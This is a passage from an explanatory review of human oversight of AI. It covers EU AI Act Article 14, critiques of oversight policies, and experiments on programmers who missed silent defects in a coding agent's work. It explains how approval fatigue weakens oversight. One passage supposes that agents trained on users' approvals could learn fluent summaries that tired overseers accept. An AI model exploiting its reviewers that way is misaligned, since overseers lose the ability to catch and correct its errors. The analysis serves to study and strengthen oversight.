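Several researchers recommend regular work with the AI switched off. Natali and colleagues compare this to aviation, where US regulators urge airlines to have pilots practise flying manually. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. Separate records would reveal a decline in skill that a single accuracy figure could hide, since good software may make up for a doctor's weaker reading until the software fails.

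But unaided work alone may not be enough to preserve skill. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still performed 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more unaided practice than an occasional training session would provide. If AI did cause their detection rate to fall, that much practice did not prevent it. Feedback on what they had missed, or a reminder to search the whole bowel wall, might have helped more than turning the system off.

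## Human review in law and in the supervision of AI agents

Even after a radiologist's skill has faded, the law may still depend on them to catch the software's mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and asylum decisions. Software developers have also begun to hand whole tasks to AI agents and rely on a person to approve the results.

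### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14*, published on the European Commission's website, requires providers (the companies that develop high-risk systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

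As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee the system must be able to

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- override its output or decide not to use it, and
- bring it to a safe stop.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas could deprive someone of their liberty. The reviewers start from the match the system proposes, so they could make the same mistake.

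Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names automation bias but no others, such as algorithm aversion, and its drafting history barely explains the choice.

Article 14 does not apply yet because an amending law (Council of the EU, 2026) postponed it. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains which systems each application date covers in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

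| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI inside products that EU product-safety law covers | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore keep using older recruitment software for years without meeting Article 14.

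### Whether awareness changes behaviour

People can know about a bias and still show it. The students in the 1999 flight simulation knew that their aid could fail, yet they followed most of its wrong directives. Participants in that experiment and in the trial with the false engine-fire message weren't told about automation bias itself, so the results don't directly test the awareness that Article 14 requires. But they suggest that a general warning is weak protection, and learning about automation bias doesn't reduce the number of X-rays a radiologist has to read.

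The Act also places the duty concerning automation bias partly on the wrong party. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the bias depends on workload, tiredness, training and accountability as well as on the system's design. The deployer controls most of these factors, but only the provider has an explicit duty. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that Articles 14 and 26, read together, also require deployers to raise awareness of it.

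They also worry that providers will only add a notice to the manual. They argue that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so the measures must make automation bias less likely. On that reading, a provider would need evidence about how people behave with its system, and a warning that didn't change that behavior would not be enough.

Enforcing such a duty would be difficult. One wrong decision isn't proof of automation bias, because a careful reviewer can make the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what the overseers were told and how quickly they decided.

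Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a provider of recruitment software treats a shortlist as fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. The software picks 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, a ratio of 75%. This fails the test, although one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who accepts the shortlist may have deferred to the software, or may have reasonably decided that the numbers were too small to matter.

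The emphasis on over-reliance could also lead providers to encourage under-reliance. A provider could reduce the number of wrong recommendations that people accept by casting doubt on all of them. People would then reject more good recommendations, which would harm the deployer and the people affected.

### Reviewers who absorb the blame

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, makes a broader objection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore give a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause.

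A benefits agency might buy software that often flags honest claims as fraudulent, then give each caseworker three minutes to review a flag and a daily review target. If a family wrongly loses its income, the agency can blame the caseworker who approved the decision. She had the authority to overrule the software, but too little time to find the mistake. Green made a similar point about overseers with tight schedules and many cases, as summarised on the Ford School's page *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

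Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans would work. The public could then review the proposal and reject it before the agency adopted the algorithm.

Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of Article 14 partly answers Green's objection, since a reviewer in name only would not count as effective oversight. But it leaves the deployer to make the review work once the system is in use, whereas Green wants evidence before deployment that the review works.

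Human review also works better in some settings than the first flaw Green identifies would imply. In the ECG study, doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first corrected many of its mistakes. But in the heart-sound experiment, few participants mentioned unprompted that their AI had deteriorated, the kind of malfunction overseers are expected to notice under Article 14. These mixed results support Green's demand for evidence about the particular task better than they support a general claim that oversight fails.

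### From advice to approval

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps. A coding agent, for example, might plan a change to a program, edit several files, run tests and correct its own errors, asking its user to approve some of these actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that these requests make the user an overseer as well. She has to judge whether each action is safe while trying to get her own work done.

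This differs from a single piece of advice in several ways:

- **There is more to check.** An agent can produce plans, commands, reasoning and files faster than anyone can read them.
- **The user has no answer of her own.** A radiologist can read an X-ray before she sees the software's verdict. Someone who asks an agent to write a program has nothing to compare it with, and writing her own version first would defeat the purpose. Researchers can't calculate RAIR or RSR in such cases either.
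- **The mistake may lie several steps back.** If an agent misreads an instruction at the third step, the next twenty may all look sensible.
- **The steps have consequences.** An agent may delete a file or make a payment before anyone sees the finished result.

If an AI agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and mistakes are independent, about 26% of 30-step tasks will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99³⁰). But if the user is asked to approve every step, about 99 of every 100 requests will be for a correct step, so the user gets little practice at refusing.

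### How programmers checked a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed how closely people check an agent's work from one task to the next. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

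The main experiment involved 36 people who knew the programming language Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. Participants had to run an automatic test before handing in the code. The researchers told them in advance that the test covered only basic functions. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, had a silent defect on another and a visible defect on the third. Silent defects passed the test, while visible defects failed it and triggered a comment pointing out the problem.

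In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). The table shows how far they got.

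| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check.)

Most of the 43 failures therefore happened despite some checking. Participants relied on the required test alone in only six. In 28 others, their extra checks were too general or looked for the wrong problem. In five, participants had evidence of the defect but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A reminder to check would have done little to help most of these participants, who needed to know what to check.

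Participants were also confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the silent-defect tasks they failed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. They also spent longer on the tasks they got right (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though part of that time must have been spent on the repair.

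Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents, which made no clear difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. An agent may therefore be riskiest for beginners, who get the most help from it but cannot judge the code it lets them produce.

### How scrutiny rose and fell

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but recognised defects more often in the second. Between rounds, they saw which of their first three solutions had failed. This feedback may have taught them to check better, but because every participant received it, practice could also explain the improvement. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap, which would be a less useful lesson for ordinary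 work.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive, because the group with the task in between had only six people.

It may be weaker still, because the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. The overall success rate of 40% for silent defects that came after a visible failure implies 14 successes in 35 tasks, but the successes in the two groups (12 and 1) add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate becomes 2 in 11, and a simple comparison of the two groups no longer shows a clear difference (p ≈ 0.14). Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

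The experiment used short tasks with planted defects, some much harder to find than others. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. The overall rate of 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how often programmers catch mistakes at work.

### What an approval rate can show

Mitchell and colleagues define "approval fatigue" as users no longer paying attention to what they approve because an agent asks for permission so often. This resembles alert fatigue in clinics. Mitchell and colleagues do not give a figure for how often users approve requests.

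In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants handed in flawed code in 61% of the tasks with a silent defect. This figure measures how often people accepted finished work, and they might respond differently to a request to run a single command. In the interviews, some users said they approved commands without examining them, and one watched YouTube while the agent worked.

An approval rate means little unless we also know how many requests deserved approval. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, four of which are harmful. A careful user who refuses only those four approves 98% of the requests, but so does a user who approves all the harmful ones and refuses four harmless ones by mistake. A user who approves everything has a rate of 100%, only two points higher. If the rate rises over several months, users may have stopped reading the requests, or the agent may have improved.

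Planted errors would distinguish between these possibilities. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known mistakes into an agent's output and recording whether the overseer catches them. Overseers who miss them could then take a break or receive more training.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer," and not only through fatigue. As an agent takes over more of the work, its user understands the work less, loses practice and becomes less able to notice when something has gone wrong. If developers then train the agent on users' approvals, it may learn to produce fluent summaries that tired people accept, which would weaken oversight further.

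This is a position paper with no new experiment, and its evidence supports some parts of the argument better than others. The most direct evidence comes from research on experienced developers, who assumed an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In the later experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some participants also treated a passed test as proof.

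The claim that people get worse over time relies more on Bainbridge's argument, research on other kinds of automation and studies of chatbot use, including the small brain-recording study of essay writers. The paper describes no study that tested people before and after months of supervising agents. It also cites complaints from a blog and a Reddit post, which show that some people find the work tedious but not how common this is. Mitchell and colleagues infer the possible training loop from how developers train and evaluate agents.

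They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise while it is still working. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The better results in the second round of the programming experiment suggest that people might, at least if they find out what they missed, though at work a silent defect may go unnoticed for months.

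Another objection is that clearer explanations and better records of an agent's actions would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but note that someone still has to read them. Their reply to the suggestion that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary is that nobody has yet demonstrated such agents and that current rules require oversight anyway.

### Friction for agents, tested and proposed

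Mitchell and colleagues list many possible remedies, some for developers of agents and others for organisations that use them. The table compares the main ones with the experiments described above.

| Form of friction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A test that the agent's code must pass | Tried with a coding agent: participants readily noticed defects that failed the test but missed most that passed it |
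| Questions about a model's plan before reviewing its draft | Tried on writing tasks by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues: no clear improvement over no questions |
| Recording one's own view first, or choosing when to see the AI's output | Tried with single pieces of advice, with mixed results; proposed for agents |
| Approval only for consequential actions | Proposed |
| Review of a finished batch of work instead of every step | Proposed |
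| Planted errors that test the overseer | Proposed as a routine check on overseers |
| Breaks, shifts and regular work without AI | Proposed for overseers of agents |

The required test may have falsely reassured some participants about silent defects. Dissanayake and colleagues had no comparison group without it, so their experiment can't show how many would otherwise have looked harder.

Batch review might be a better use of time than approving every step, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that checking one step of the same 30-step task takes a minute and catches 80% of mistakes. Checking every step then takes 30 minutes per task and finds one mistake for every 125 minutes of work. If reviewing the finished result takes 10 minutes and catches 60% of flawed results, it finds one flawed result for every 64 minutes.

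Batch review would still miss more mistakes in total, and it comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file. This favours requiring approval before irreversible actions and reviewing the rest together. However, the comparison depends on the assumed catch rates, and a mistake made in the third step may be much harder to find at the end than it is in the example.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring overseers, for instance by tracking whether they review faster as the agent's work gets more complex. They acknowledge that employers could misuse such data to judge staff, and that people may start working to improve the measure itself.

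Simple measures of activity could also be misleading. In the programming experiment, participants who fixed a silent defect went without typing for 62% of the task on average, compared with 43% for those who did not fix it. The more successful participants may have been reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. An employer who took constant typing as a sign of attention would have rated the less successful participants more highly.
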